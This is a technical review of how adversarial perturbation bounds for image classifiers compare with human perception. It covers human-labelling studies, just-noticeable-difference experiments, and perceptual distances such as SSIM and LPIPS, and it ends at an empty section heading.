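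Their thresholds for colour images were generous too. An $L_\infty$ distance of 0.1 is about three times the usual 8/255, and an $L_2$ distance of 6 is twelve times the 0.5 that RobustBench later adopted. They found no published upper limit for $L_2$, so they picked 6 and cited their own result (89% against 93%) to support it. That difference was not statistically significant, but with only 38 and 25 people in the two groups, the study could easily have missed a real difference. They concede that it may be impossible to fool people at lower thresholds, though attacks on the network might then fail as well.

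### Why a tighter bound does not solve the problem

Lowering $\varepsilon$ would exclude the misleading images, but it would also exclude more of the images that people read correctly. Sharif and colleagues slightly rotated thumbnails of a dog and a horse, which a network then classified as a cat and a truck. The rotated thumbnails were more than two and a half times as far from their originals in $L_2$ as the misleading colour pictures, and nearly nine times as far in $L_\infty$. No viewers labelled the rotated thumbnails in this study, but the dog is still recognisable. A bound loose enough to admit the rotated dog would also admit the plain grey rectangle that Mądry and colleagues used to show that a result was impossible.

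Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, put this problem in mathematical form. For an image $x$ with the label $y$, they define the size of the smallest perturbation that turns it into something else:

$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\|\Delta\| : \mathcal{O}(x + \Delta) \notin \{y, \bot\}\}$$

Here $\mathcal{O}$ is the label that people give, and $\bot$ means that they cannot name the picture. Suppose that a model never changes its answer inside a bound $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is at least $\varepsilon^*(x)$, people change their answer somewhere inside the bound and the model doesn't, so the model must be wrong about some image there. If $\varepsilon$ is smaller, the model may still mislabel an image far outside the bound that people label the same way as $x$, such as a rotated dog. No value of $\varepsilon$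 prevents both errors if some images that keep their label are further from $x$ than some that lose it.

They also prove that it would be hard to replace the norm with a distance that always agrees with the labels. They call a distance "aligned" if every image with the same label as $x$ is closer to $x$ than any image with a different label. Anyone who had such a distance could classify images perfectly by storing one example of each class and choosing the nearest, so building the distance is as hard as solving the whole recognition task. But this definition requires every photograph of a dog to be closer to a given dog photograph than any photograph of a cat is. A researcher who studies small perturbations only needs a distance that works close to the original image, and the proof doesn't rule that out.

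### Models that ignore a real change

On MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues searched for images just beyond $\varepsilon^*(x)$. To alter an 8, for instance, their program slightly rotates, shifts and resizes each training image of another digit, then picks the one that overlaps most with the 8. The $L_0$ version groups the differing pixels into clusters and copies only the clusters needed to make the new digit. The $L_\infty$ version blends the 8 towards the other digit as far as the bound allows. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand.

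Tramèr and colleagues had forty people each label 100 digits, half of which were unmodified. They counted a label as changed if at least 70% of the viewers chose the same new digit.

| Images | Labels changed |
|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0% |
| $L_0$, about 26 pixels changed | 55% |
| $L_\infty$ of 0.3, automatic | 21% |
| $L_\infty$ of 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| $L_\infty$ of 0.4, automatic | 37% |
| $L_\infty$ of 0.4, by hand | 88% |

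Roughly a quarter of the MNIST digits could become other digits within the conventional $L_\infty$ bound of 0.3. Some answers that the benchmark counts as errors may therefore be correct, which undermines the defence of the norm bound as a test problem, at least on this dataset.

Training a model to resist perturbations makes this worse, because it teaches the model to keep its answer throughout the bound. On the images at 0.3 that had changed label, an ordinary network agreed with people's new label 33% of the time, while Mądry and colleagues' network, trained to resist perturbations of that size, never did so. These percentages come from a small set of images, but the pattern held when Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks against different bounds. The larger the bound, the less often the network agreed with people about the changed digits. Even networks trained to resist perturbations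 below 0.1 did worse than the undefended one. Rotating and shifting the training digits as well helped, but the networks trained against large bounds still agreed with people less often than the undefended network did.

A certificate of robustness does not protect against perturbations that change the label people give. Tramèr and colleagues tested a model with a proof that at least 87% of its answers on the MNIST test set would stay correct under any $L_\infty$ perturbation up to 0.4. On their 100 automatically generated images at that size, the model gave the original label 96% of the time, consistent with the proof. But it agreed with the labels people gave those images only 63% of the time, and only 12% of the time on the images made by hand. The proof is valid, but it assumes that the original label is still correct.

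MNIST is an extreme case, since its usual bound is almost ten times 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because no other dataset had models that resisted such large perturbations.

### Photographs and the usual bounds

Adversarial changes can also alter the labels people give to larger pictures, so the effect is not just a matter of people struggling with thumbnails. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) altered photographs of 224 by 224 pixels within an $L_2$ bound of 30. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and then chose from nine kinds of animal. Random noise of this size does not stop people from recognising the object, and neither did an attack on an ordinary network. When the researchers attacked a network that they had trained to resist small perturbations, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched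 the original. When the researchers aimed for a particular animal, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference.

As in the study by Sharif and colleagues, the distance stayed the same while people's answers changed completely. But the $L_2$ bound of 30 is larger than the distance of about 24 produced by moving every colour value by 16/255, so the result does not show that people would misname photographs at the usual $L_\infty$ bounds.

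It does show that the choice of target network matters. This is probably because an ordinary network reacts to fine patterns that mean nothing to people, which an attack can exploit. Adversarial training removes much of that weakness, so the attack has to change features that people use too. If so, typical attack images will move closer to the worst that the bound permits as defences improve.

This may already be happening on CIFAR-10 at the standard bound of 8/255. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a network that withstood RobustBench's standard attacks on 73.71% of the 10,000 test pictures. Three people and GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 altered pictures that the network got wrong. The people averaged about 64%, well below their accuracy on the originals. The researchers classed 727 pictures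 as invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. Most of the people made the same mistake as the network on 39% of those. Without the invalid pictures, the network's score rises to 79.49%.

All three people belonged to the research team, so they were not independent viewers. The count of 727 is also a rough estimate. A picture counted as valid if two of the four labellers got it right, or if one did with high confidence. This rule does not account for pictures whose originals were also hard to name, which is a concern with 32-pixel photographs. Bartoldson and colleagues published some of the images as an online quiz so that others could check the estimate.

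In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) describes showing a lecture audience two images altered within 8/255, with a short list of labels to choose from. The audience mostly agreed with the model's wrong answers, taking a house for a road and the sea for a mountain. This anecdote involves only two hand-picked images, so it cannot show how often this happens.

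*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason not to use a robust network's answer in place of a person's label. To test whether robust networks see images much as people do, the study generated 1,008 images that each made two robust networks disagree, and asked 60 people to choose between the two networks' answers. Each of the four networks used agreed with people about half the time. The design almost guarantees this result, because a person who agrees with one network must disagree with the other, so the average has to be 50%. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust networks that played no part in making the images. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The study does not test a norm bound, because Reznik and colleagues did not keep their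 images within a bound of any original.

### When people's choices shift but their labels do not

Some experiments find that a perturbation influences people without changing what they would call the picture. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* reports on 38 people who saw each image for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of high-contrast patterns to cut short further processing. They then chose between two labels, such as cat and dog. The perturbations moved each colour value by up to 32 steps out of 255. The researchers chose this limit so that the perturbations would be noticeable but too small to change which object someone with time to look would see.

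For comparison, the researchers added the same perturbations upside down. A flipped perturbation has the same size under all three norms, but it no longer lines up with the picture. People made more mistakes when the perturbation was the right way up, so its size alone did not cause the extra errors. In another condition, neither label was correct. People might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog", by up to 40 steps this time, and have to call it a cat or a dog. More than half the time, they chose the label that the attack had aimed for.

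*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) gives the size of the effect for a brief-viewing experiment of the same design, also with 38 people and 32 steps. The error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the adversarial perturbations than with the flipped ones. About 50 other people labelled cats and dogs with no time limit and still got the great majority right, mislabelling 13.5% of the altered images compared with 8.9% of the flipped ones.

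When people can choose from only two labels, a wrong answer is hard to interpret. Someone who picks "dog" may have seen a dog, or may have seen a poor picture of a cat and guessed. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) reports that people and networks agreed only weakly on adversarial images, and that the level of agreement depended on which answers people could choose from. Some of the agreement seemed to come from educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour. When the researchers controlled for such features, agreement fell to near chance. The same caution applies to Fort's short list of labels, and less strongly to the ten categories that Sharif and colleagues offered.

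Veerabadran and colleagues also tested much smaller perturbations, of 2 to 16 steps, with no time limit. In each of three experiments, nearly 400 people saw two altered versions of the same picture side by side and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. In one experiment, the picture showed neither of the things people were asked about, so they might have to choose which of two omelettes looked more like a cat. People chose the version altered to be classified as "cat" more often than the other, even when no colour value had changed by more than 2 steps.

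At 2 steps, they chose that version 52% of the time. A network that had played no part in making the images did so 85.3% of the time. To see how small the human effect is, suppose that a viewer follows the perturbation on a fraction $p$ of the trials and picks at random on the rest. The viewer then chooses the targeted version on a fraction

$$p + \frac{1 - p}{2}$$

of all trials. For people, 52% gives $p = 0.04$, so the perturbation would decide one choice in 25. For the network, $p$ is about 0.71.

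This bias is statistically reliable because so many people took part, and it means that even a change of 2/255 has some effect on human vision. But it falls far short of a changed label, for which Tramèr and colleagues required 70% of viewers to agree on a new name for the picture. A person can find one omelette slightly more cat-like than another without doubting that both are omelettes. When Veerabadran and colleagues asked people to classify single altered images, the participants made relatively few errors, even at 16 steps.

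## Testing a bound against the point where people notice a change

A bound can pass the label test and still allow visible changes, so researchers measure the *just-noticeable difference*, the smallest change along a given direction that a viewer reports seeing. A direction is a fixed pattern of pixel changes that can be made stronger or weaker, such as red dots at certain places in a photograph.

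Sen and colleagues use these thresholds to test whether any norm matches human sight. If one does, then for some $p$ every original image $x$ has a radius $r(x)$ such that people notice a difference exactly when

$$\|x' - x\|_p \geq r(x)$$

All the just-noticeable images made from one original would then lie at the same distance from it, whatever the direction. Researchers can check this without knowing the radius by finding the thresholds in several directions and comparing their distances. The test is also lenient, because it allows each photograph its own radius, whereas researchers normally use one $\varepsilon$ for a whole dataset.

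### Thresholds in ten directions

Sen and colleagues took three ImageNet photographs that often appear in papers on adversarial attacks (a panda, a macaw and a cat), each 299 by 299 pixels, and altered them in ten directions. They designed eight of these by hand. The smallest changed a single colour value, and the others changed 288 values, 30,603 values or all 268,203. Some changed only red and others all three colours. The changed pixels were in a central box, scattered at random or around the animal's eyes. Within each of these directions, every changed value moved by the same number of steps on the 0 to 255 scale. The other two directions came from attacking the Inception v3 network with the single-step method and PGD.

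The team recruited 68 people on Mechanical Turk. In each trial, a viewer started from the original image, raised the strength of the change one step at a time with an arrow key, and stopped when the picture looked just noticeably different. In the hand-designed directions, viewers could give up if they had noticed no change by step 128. Four extra trials checked attention by leaving a picture unchanged until step 20 and then making it very noisy. The team analyzed only the results from the 42 people who stopped between steps 18 and 22 in all four.

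The distances did not agree. Here are some of the medians, on the 0 to 255 scale:

| Norm | Photograph | Larger distance | Smaller distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_1$ | Panda | 1,068,581 (single-step attack) | 8,928 (96 scattered pixels) |
| $L_2$ | Macaw | 4,402 (whole picture) | 1,049 (PGD) |
| $L_\infty$ | Cat | 35 (small box) | 12 (large box) |

The $L_1$ norm is the sum of all the changes. The $L_0$ norm fails for a simpler reason. It does not depend on how strong the change is, yet viewers noticed the same set of altered pixels at one strength and missed it at another.

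### Ruling out every norm at once

A table like this tests one norm at a time, and somebody could always propose another value of $p$. To deal with all of them together, Sen and colleagues compared perturbations that change the same number of values. If $s$ values each move by $a$ steps, the size of the perturbation is

$$\left(s \cdot a^p\right)^{1/p} = a\, s^{1/p}$$

Suppose that two such perturbations of the same photograph become just noticeable at strengths $a_1$ and $a_2$. If a norm matched human sight, they would be the same size:

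$$a_1 s^{1/p} = a_2 s^{1/p} \;\Rightarrow\; a_1 = a_2$$

The factor $s^{1/p}$ cancels, so the two strengths must be equal whatever $p$ is. In the cat image, one perturbation changed the red value of 288 scattered pixels and another changed that of 288 pixels around the eyes. The median viewer noticed the scattered dots at 62 steps and the dots around the eyes at 37. If both sets of thresholds came from the same distribution, a gap this large would appear less than once in 10,000 experiments, even after correcting for the paper's nine tests.

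The panda image gave a second counterexample. Viewers noticed changes to the red values of 288 scattered pixels at a median of 57.5 steps, but they noticed the same number of changes at a median of 31 steps when those changes covered all three colour values of 96 scattered pixels.

Under every norm with a finite $p$ above zero, a perturbation that changes more values should also become visible at a lower strength. This was mostly true, but in the panda picture, viewers noticed a change to a large central box at a median of 6 steps and a change to the whole picture only at 9.5. Sen and colleagues suspect that the edge of the box, which a change to the whole picture doesn't have, stood out against the black and white animal.

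### How far off each norm is

The two boxes on the cat show how the norms go wrong. The small box covers 288 values, and viewers noticed it at 35 steps. The large box covers 30,603 values, so a norm that matched their sight would put its threshold at

$$35 \times \left(\frac{288}{30{,}603}\right)^{1/p}$$

| Norm | Predicted threshold for the large box |
|---|---|
| $L_1$ | 0.3 |
| $L_2$ | 3.4 |
| 3-norm | 7.4 |
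| $L_\infty$ | 35 |
| *What viewers reported* | *12* |

Extra area made the change easier to see, but much less so than $L_1$ or $L_2$ implies. $L_\infty$ does not depend on area. A norm with $p$ between 2 and $\infty$ does better, and Sen and colleagues found that the 3-norm varied least across their data as a whole.

The just-noticeable distance still varied a lot. *Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception*, a later paper on the same experiment by Sen, Zhu and colleagues, divides the largest just-noticeable distance from each photograph by the smallest. A perfect measure would give a ratio of 1. Depending on the photograph and on how the researchers treated the trials in which people gave up, the ratio was 6 to 20 for the 3-norm, 14 to 24 for $L_\infty$ and 46 to 163 for $L_2$. On the panda, $L_\infty$ did slightly better than the 3-norm.

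A bound tight enough to exclude every change that the median viewer noticed will also exclude some changes many times larger than the bound that this viewer missed. Testing ten directions can underestimate the worst case but not overestimate it. The exact figures depend on which ten the researchers chose, and much of the $L_2$ ratio comes from comparing a change to a single red value with a change to the whole picture. The single-value thresholds are also the least certain, because the viewer gave up in about half of those trials.

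The usual bound of 8 steps was too loose for one attack and too tight for another. In the single-step attack on the panda, viewers noticed a change at 4 steps, so the bound allows pictures that an inspector would catch. With the small box on the cat, the network began to label the picture "lynx" at 20 steps, but the median viewer noticed no change until 35. A defender who considers only changes of up to 8 steps would ignore the pictures between 20 and 35 steps, which fool the network before the median viewer notices a change.

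### How much the thresholds can support

Sen and colleagues list their use of only three photographs as a limitation. The main argument requires only one counterexample, so the small sample is a much bigger problem for anyone who wants to use the thresholds themselves. For example, a threshold of 4 steps for the panda photograph isn't a good reason to use the same threshold for chest X-rays.

The viewers knew that a change was coming and could return to the original, so the thresholds measure how large a change can be before someone looking for it notices. A guard who sees only the altered picture would probably need a much larger change before suspecting anything. The thresholds are medians, so about half of the viewers noticed smaller changes.

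When viewers stop at the first change they notice, each decides how sure to be, and a cautious person will press the key a few more times. *Assessing invariance to affine transformations in image quality metrics* (2024) describes a more accurate method, in which people make forced choices at a fixed set of distances. They are right half the time when they can't see a difference, and the researcher reads the threshold off the curve of accuracy against distance. Measuring one threshold took 1,500 choices from five people, which helps explain why Sen and colleagues settled for one answer per person in each of 30 trials.

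The same people saw dots on the eyes 25 steps sooner than scattered ones, which personal caution cannot explain. Practice might explain a little of the gap. The researchers showed everyone the trials in the same shuffled order, so viewers may have known the cat better by the time they reached one of the two perturbations. But this is unlikely to account for all 25 steps.

### Putting altered images in order

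A norm that misplaces the point where people notice a change might still rank altered images correctly, from most to least like the original. Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019), in *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, tested this for $L_1$. They had built an attack that uses a person in place of a norm. A search program generates altered images, the person picks those closest to the original, and the program generates new ones from these picks. Before relying on one person's judgment, they wanted to know whether people agree on which images are closest.

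Twenty students and researchers looked at ten pictures, drawn from a set of traffic signs and from CIFAR-10. Each picture came with up to 20 altered versions that had fooled a network, and the viewers chose the five closest to it. Write $h$ for a list with a 1 for each version that somebody picked and a 0 for the rest, and $\bar{h}$ for the average of all 20 people's lists. Salamati and colleagues measured disagreement as

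$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|_1$$

The sum is halved because swapping one pick for another changes two entries. People differed from the group average by 0.73 picks, and the five images closest in $L_1$ differed from it by 1.18.

$L_1$ ranks images differently from people, as Salamati and colleagues conclude, but the gap is modest. Five random picks from the 20 versions would score 3.75, so $L_1$'s score was much closer to a typical person's than to chance. The task was probably also easy, because all the versions of each picture came from the same search and so were likely to be altered in similar ways. Sen and colleagues, by contrast, deliberately compared boxes, dots and attacks. A norm may rank perturbations of one kind quite well but fail when the kinds differ.

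### What people notice at the usual bounds

Researchers can also fix the bound and count how many people notice the change, rather than look for a threshold. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, ran the largest such study covered here, with 330 people from Prolific. Each person viewed 50 pictures of birds, one at a time, and judged whether each was altered. The pictures were ten photographs, each shown in its original form and in four copies altered within $L_\infty$ bounds of 1, 2, 4 and 8 steps out of 255. Before starting, everyone saw one example altered at 8 steps and another at 1 step, each next to an unaltered picture.

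People did poorly at 1 and 2 steps. At 4 steps they identified a majority of the altered pictures, and at 8 steps more than 80%. (The bound of "4.8" in the paper's introduction is probably a misprint for 4 and 8, since the study did not use that level.) Redgrave and Czajka infer that pictures altered at 8 steps may be too easy to notice to count as successful attacks, and that defenders should worry more about small bounds.

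These detection rates need to be compared with how often people wrongly called the originals altered, which the paper plots but leaves out of its discussion. Four in five of the pictures were altered, which could encourage viewers to answer "altered" when unsure. The steep rise from 1 step to 8 is more convincing than any single rate, because the same people judged the same birds at every level and a habit of answering "altered" would raise the rate at every level.

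The design also mixes a test of realism with a test of whether people notice a change. The viewers judged each picture alone, but they saw every bird five times and could compare the versions from memory. They had also just learned what the perturbation looks like. Redgrave and Czajka go too far when they suggest that untrained operators could usually identify the cause of a model's failure at 8 steps, because a working operator gets neither the examples nor the warning.

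Other studies at the same bound found quite different results. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, viewers flagged only about a quarter of the altered pictures at 8 steps. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) alters photographs of faces to stop people from using them to customise image generators. Viewers who compared the altered faces with the originals were right 60.8% of the time at 8 steps and wrong 65% of the time at 4 steps. The paper calls the 4-step result chance level, although guessing between two equally likely answers would produce 50%.

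These studies used different pictures, attacks and questions, so comparing them can't show which difference matters most. Zhao and colleagues ran another experiment that varied only the attack. Ten people each saw 40 pictures, ten from each of four attacks, all with a bound of 16 steps. They were told that exactly half of the pictures were altered, though all of them were, and had to select the 20 that looked most altered. They chose 84% of the pictures from an attack called AnyAttack, 54% from one called SSA-CWA, and 30% and 32% from two versions of a third. Because everyone had to select half of the pictures, the four figures must average 50%. They show which attacks are easier to see, but not how often people would notice them. Even so, people selected AnyAttack pictures nearly three times as often as pictures from the least selected attack at the same $\varepsilon$.

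### Why equal distances look different

Vision scientists have studied for decades what makes a faint pattern visible. *A Turing Test for artificial nets devoted to vision* (Vila-Tomás, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues, 2026) compiles ten basic properties of early human vision for testing whether a network sees as people do. Several of these properties are directly relevant to norm bounds.

People's *contrast sensitivity* depends on how fine a pattern is, and they need much more contrast to see very fine patterns than moderately coarse ones. A perturbation that raises and lowers alternate pixels by 8 steps, like a tiny chessboard, is the same size under every norm as one that raises and lowers broad bands by 8 steps. On a sharp screen at arm's length, the chessboard may blend into the picture while the bands show up as stripes. How fine a pattern looks also depends on screen size and viewing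 distance, so the same file can look unaltered across a room and obviously altered close up.

Vila-Tomás and colleagues list separate sensitivity curves for colour and brightness. People see fine detail mainly through differences in brightness, and on an ordinary screen red supplies only about a fifth of the brightness of white. Changing all three colours of a pixel therefore changes its brightness far more than changing red alone. This probably explains why, on the panda, people noticed 96 pixels changed in all three colours at about half the strength they needed to notice 288 pixels changed only in red. A pixel norm, however, counts equal steps of red, green or blue as the same amount of change.

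Sen and colleagues attribute the cat result to attention, since people tend to look at eyes. That is plausible, but the dots around the eyes were also much closer together than the dots scattered over the whole picture, and a tight cluster may be easier to see wherever it is. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations. Under either one, the norms fail to capture the effect because they ignore how the changes are arranged.

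Whether people notice a change also depends on the background. A pattern is harder to see on top of another pattern, especially one of similar fineness and orientation, an effect vision scientists call *masking*. Eight steps of noise may be invisible in gravel but easy to see in a clear sky. *Image content is more important than Bouma's Law for scene metamers* reports a related effect in photographs. How well people detected a small distorted patch away from the centre of their gaze depended on whether it lay in a region that looked like a scene or like a texture.

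Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight*, turned masking into an attack. They scored every pixel by the variety of grey levels around it, using the entropy

$$S = -\sum_k q_k \log q_k$$

where $q_k$ is the share of nearby pixels at grey level $k$. An even patch of sky scores close to zero and a tangle of leaves scores high. The attack then altered only pixels whose score passed a threshold. With fewer pixels to work on, it needs more rounds to fool the network, so the pixels that it does alter end up further from their original values.

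In a test of an attack on the busy regions of images, 35 people looked at pairs of pictures for five seconds each and said whether the two were identical or different. Each of 80 ImageNet photographs appeared once beside an exact copy, once beside a version altered by an ordinary repeated-step attack, and once beside a version altered by the busy-region attack. People called the pictures identical less than half the time for the ordinary attack and more than half the time for the busy-region attack. The average gap was about 2.3 standard deviations, which is very large for a study of this kind.

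In Göpfert and colleagues' study, people almost always recognised exact copies as identical to the originals, but they called the hidden versions identical significantly less often. Although the changes were much harder to see, some viewers still saw some of them, which contradicts the study's conclusion that people do not perceive the hidden versions as different. The results also do not validate any conventional value of $\varepsilon$, because both attacks ran until the network was 99% certain of the wrong answer, and the bound of 1.0 on a scale from 0 to 1 did not limit the changes.

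A perturbation with a smaller norm isn't necessarily less visible. For example, moving a perturbation from the sky in a photo to the leaves can make it harder to notice even if its $L_\infty$ norm increases. A uniform bound doesn't account for this, since it allows the same amount of change in both regions.

Busy regions do not always hide changes, however. *Spatial structure, phase, and the contrast of natural images* reports that people were best at detecting patterns that resembled the photograph behind them, the opposite of what simple masking predicts. This happened because an added pattern strengthens the background's contrast when their light and dark parts line up, and people notice the difference. Shifting only this alignment could make the same pattern easily visible or impossible to detect. Göpfert and colleagues saw faint traces of the hidden attack around strong edges in their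 own pictures, which may be a related effect.

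## Replacing the viewer with a perceptual distance or a model

Pixel norms don't account for how a perturbation is arranged across the image, so some researchers replace them with a *perceptual distance*, a computed measure designed or trained to follow human judgements of similarity. Others show the altered images to a general AI model and ask it whether they look modified. Both methods cost far less than a study with viewers. An attack can also compute a perceptual distance at every step, whereas asking people at every step is rarely practical.

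### Comparing images window by window

The structural similarity index (SSIM) began as a measure of how much quality an image loses in compression. It moves a small window, for example 7 by 7 pixels, across both images and compares the contents. For one window, with $x$ from the original and $x'$ from the altered image, Sen and colleagues give the formula as

$$\text{SSIM} = \underbrace{\frac{2\mu_x\mu_{x'} + C_1}{\mu_x^2 + \mu_{x'}^2 + C_1}}_{\text{brightness}} \cdot \underbrace{\frac{2\sigma_x\sigma_{x'} + C_2}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_{x'}^2 + C_2}}_{\text{contrast}} \cdot \underbrace{\frac{\sigma_{xx'} + C_3}{\sigma_x\sigma_{x'} + C_3}}_{\text{structure}}$$

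Here $\mu$ is the average brightness, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, which measures contrast, and $\sigma_{xx'}$ is the covariance, which is high if the light and dark parts of the two images fall in the same places. The small constants keep the fractions stable in dark or flat windows. The score for the whole image is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1.

Suppose that an attack moves every pixel of a mid-grey window by 8/255. Every pixel norm gives the perturbation the same size in all three cases below, but SSIM, with the usual constants, gives very different scores:

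| Change of 8/255 to every pixel | SSIM |
|---|---|
| The whole window becomes brighter | 0.998 |
| Noise on a busy texture | 0.99 |
| Noise on a flat sky | 0.48 |

(The busy texture has a standard deviation of 0.2 on the 0 to 1 scale, and the noise raises half the pixels and lowers the rest.) SSIM therefore roughly accounts for masking.

SSIM handles movement poorly. Sharif and colleagues computed a score of only 0.36 between a picture of a horse and a slightly rotated or shifted copy. Two pictures of different animals scored 0.89, higher than the 0.77 between one of them and a noisy copy of itself. Swapping the faces of the actors Judi Dench and Daniel Craig left a score of 0.95. Meeting an SSIM threshold is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike, and Sharif and colleagues reached the same conclusion about pixel norms.

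Combining measures does not automatically help. The rotated horse still fails if an image has to pass both an SSIM threshold and a norm bound, and the swapped face still passes if an image needs to pass only one of them.

Sen and colleagues also tested SSIM on images their viewers had found just noticeably different. For the panda, SSIM scores clearly differed between a change to the whole picture and the single-step attack, although both changes were only just visible. Across the experiment, SSIM fitted the viewers' answers less well than the pixel 3-norm did.

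### Comparing images inside a network

Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) compares a neural network's responses to two images. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* after finding that networks trained to name objects also predict which images people consider similar.

The usual choice is AlexNet, an early image classifier. Both images go through the network, and LPIPS records the activations (the numbers that a layer passes on) at five layers. At each position in a layer, it rescales the activations to a vector of length 1, so that only their pattern counts. It then subtracts one image's vectors from the other's, averages the squared differences over all positions and adds up the layers. In the version without learned weights, the distance is

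$$d(x, x') = \sqrt{\sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l} \sum_{h,w} \big\|\hat{g}_l(x)_{hw} - \hat{g}_l(x')_{hw}\big\|_2^2}$$

where $\hat{g}_l$ stands for the rescaled activations of layer $l$, and $H_l$ and $W_l$ are the layer's height and width.

Zhang and colleagues also learned weights for the activations from human judgements. *GreedyPixel* (2025), which describes an attack, uses weights and omits the square root, so its LPIPS values are on a different scale from those of the formula above. The distances also depend on the network. AlexNet tends to give distances about twice as large as those from ResNet-50, a later classifier. An LPIPS value therefore means little unless the author names the network and the version.

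The human judgements come from BAPPS, a dataset that Zhang and colleagues built from about 484,000 answers. In its main test, people saw a patch of 64 by 64 pixels with two distorted versions and chose the one closer to the original. The distortions included noise, blur, colour shifts, warping, compression and the output of image-processing networks. Researchers still use BAPPS to test new models, for example in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026).

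On this test, LPIPS matches human judgments about 69% of the time. This is close to the rate at which people agree with one another, which is only 73.9% according to *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric* (2020). LPIPS also corrects a well-known fault of $L_2$, which assigns a small distance to blurring even though people see a large change.

A score on BAPPS is still indirect evidence about adversarial images. Most of the judgements are about which of two visible distortions is worse, and none of the distortions Zhang and colleagues list is an adversarial attack. The patches are also too small to show much of a scene, so a network cannot learn from them which objects look natural in any colour.

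### An attack bounded by LPIPS

*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) replaced the norm bound with a bound on unweighted LPIPS distance, $d(x, x') \leq \varepsilon$. Enforcing this bound is harder than clipping pixel values, because changing one pixel affects many activations.

Their first attack, Perceptual Projected Gradient Descent (PPGD), follows the same pattern as PGD but has to approximate both the step and the projection. Their second, the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA), adds a penalty for leaving the bound and looks for the image that maximises

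$$L(x') - \lambda \max\big(0,\ d(x, x') - \varepsilon\big)$$

The penalty is zero inside the bound and grows with the distance outside it. If a round of the search ends outside the bound, LPA multiplies $\lambda$ by ten for the next round. After five rounds, it moves any image still outside the bound back inside.

Laidlaw and colleagues collected about 14,000 answers on Mechanical Turk to find out whether people notice the results. Each participant saw one image for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and the other image for a second, then said whether the two images were the same or different. The study covered seven attacks at three bounds each, all against classifiers that the researchers had trained to resist them. The table shows how often people answered "different".

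| Attack | What it changes | Small bound | Medium bound | Large bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_\infty$ (2, 4 and 8 steps) | Colour values | 7% | 11% | 39% |
| $L_2$ | Colour values | 8% | 12% | 51% |
| JPEG | The values that a JPEG file stores | 6% | 16% | 51% |
| StAdv | The positions of pixels | 8% | 17% | 37% |
| ReColorAdv | Colours across the image | 14% | 42% | 75% |
| PPGD (0.25, 0.5 and 1) | Anything inside the LPIPS bound | 7% | 9% | 25% |
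| LPA (0.25, 0.5 and 1) | Anything inside the LPIPS bound | 14% | 27% | 45% |

People called identical pairs different only 4.1% of the time, but reported a difference more than nine times as often at the standard $L_\infty$ bound of 8/255. They saw each image for only a second and could not flick back and forth, so someone who looked longer would probably notice more.

The average LPIPS distance of an attack's images had a correlation of 0.94 with how often people noticed them. AlexNet gave the best result of the networks Laidlaw and colleagues tried, and even an untrained network did better than $L_2$.

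This correlation is between averages over many images, so it shows that LPIPS can separate conspicuous attacks from discreet ones, but not how well LPIPS predicts whether people will notice a change in a particular image. The design also builds in some correlation, because loosening an attack's bound tends to raise both its LPIPS distance and its visibility.

An LPIPS bound is also useful for training, where it doesn't have to match human sight exactly. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a classifier against images inside such a bound and tested it on the five other attacks in the table, at the medium bounds. For 32.5% of the test pictures, the classifier was correct under all five attacks. The figure was 12.3% for a classifier trained against $L_2$ attacks and 0.5% for one trained against $L_\infty$ attacks.

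### Why a similar distance failed

Sen and colleagues had tested and rejected a distance measured inside a network a year earlier. They measured how far apart the original and altered images were in the last hidden layer of Inception v3, which represents each image as 2,048 numbers. For the macaw picture, the median distance at which people just noticed a change was 1.8 for scattered red dots and 13.6 for PGD. The two would have been equal if the distance tracked what people see.

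Learned weights cannot explain why LPIPS did better, because neither team used any. The choice of layer probably matters more. LPIPS combines five layers, including early ones that respond to edges and colours, whereas Sen and colleagues used only the layer from which Inception v3 computes its answer. They had also built the PGD perturbation to change that network's answer, so it had already moved the last layer a long way by the time people could see it. The same weakness disappointed Goodfellow and colleagues when they altered the panda.

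Laidlaw and colleagues measured distance with AlexNet while attacking other networks that had been adversarially trained. Attacks on such networks tend to change features that people also use, so a distance computed inside a network is more likely to match viewers' judgments.

Sen and colleagues also used a stricter test. They required a metric to give every kind of change the same distance at the point where people notice it. Laidlaw and colleagues tested only whether attacks with larger average distances were generally easier to see. LPIPS would probably fail the stricter test, since people noticed LPA three times as often as PPGD at the same LPIPS bound of 0.5.

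### Attacks that exploit the distance

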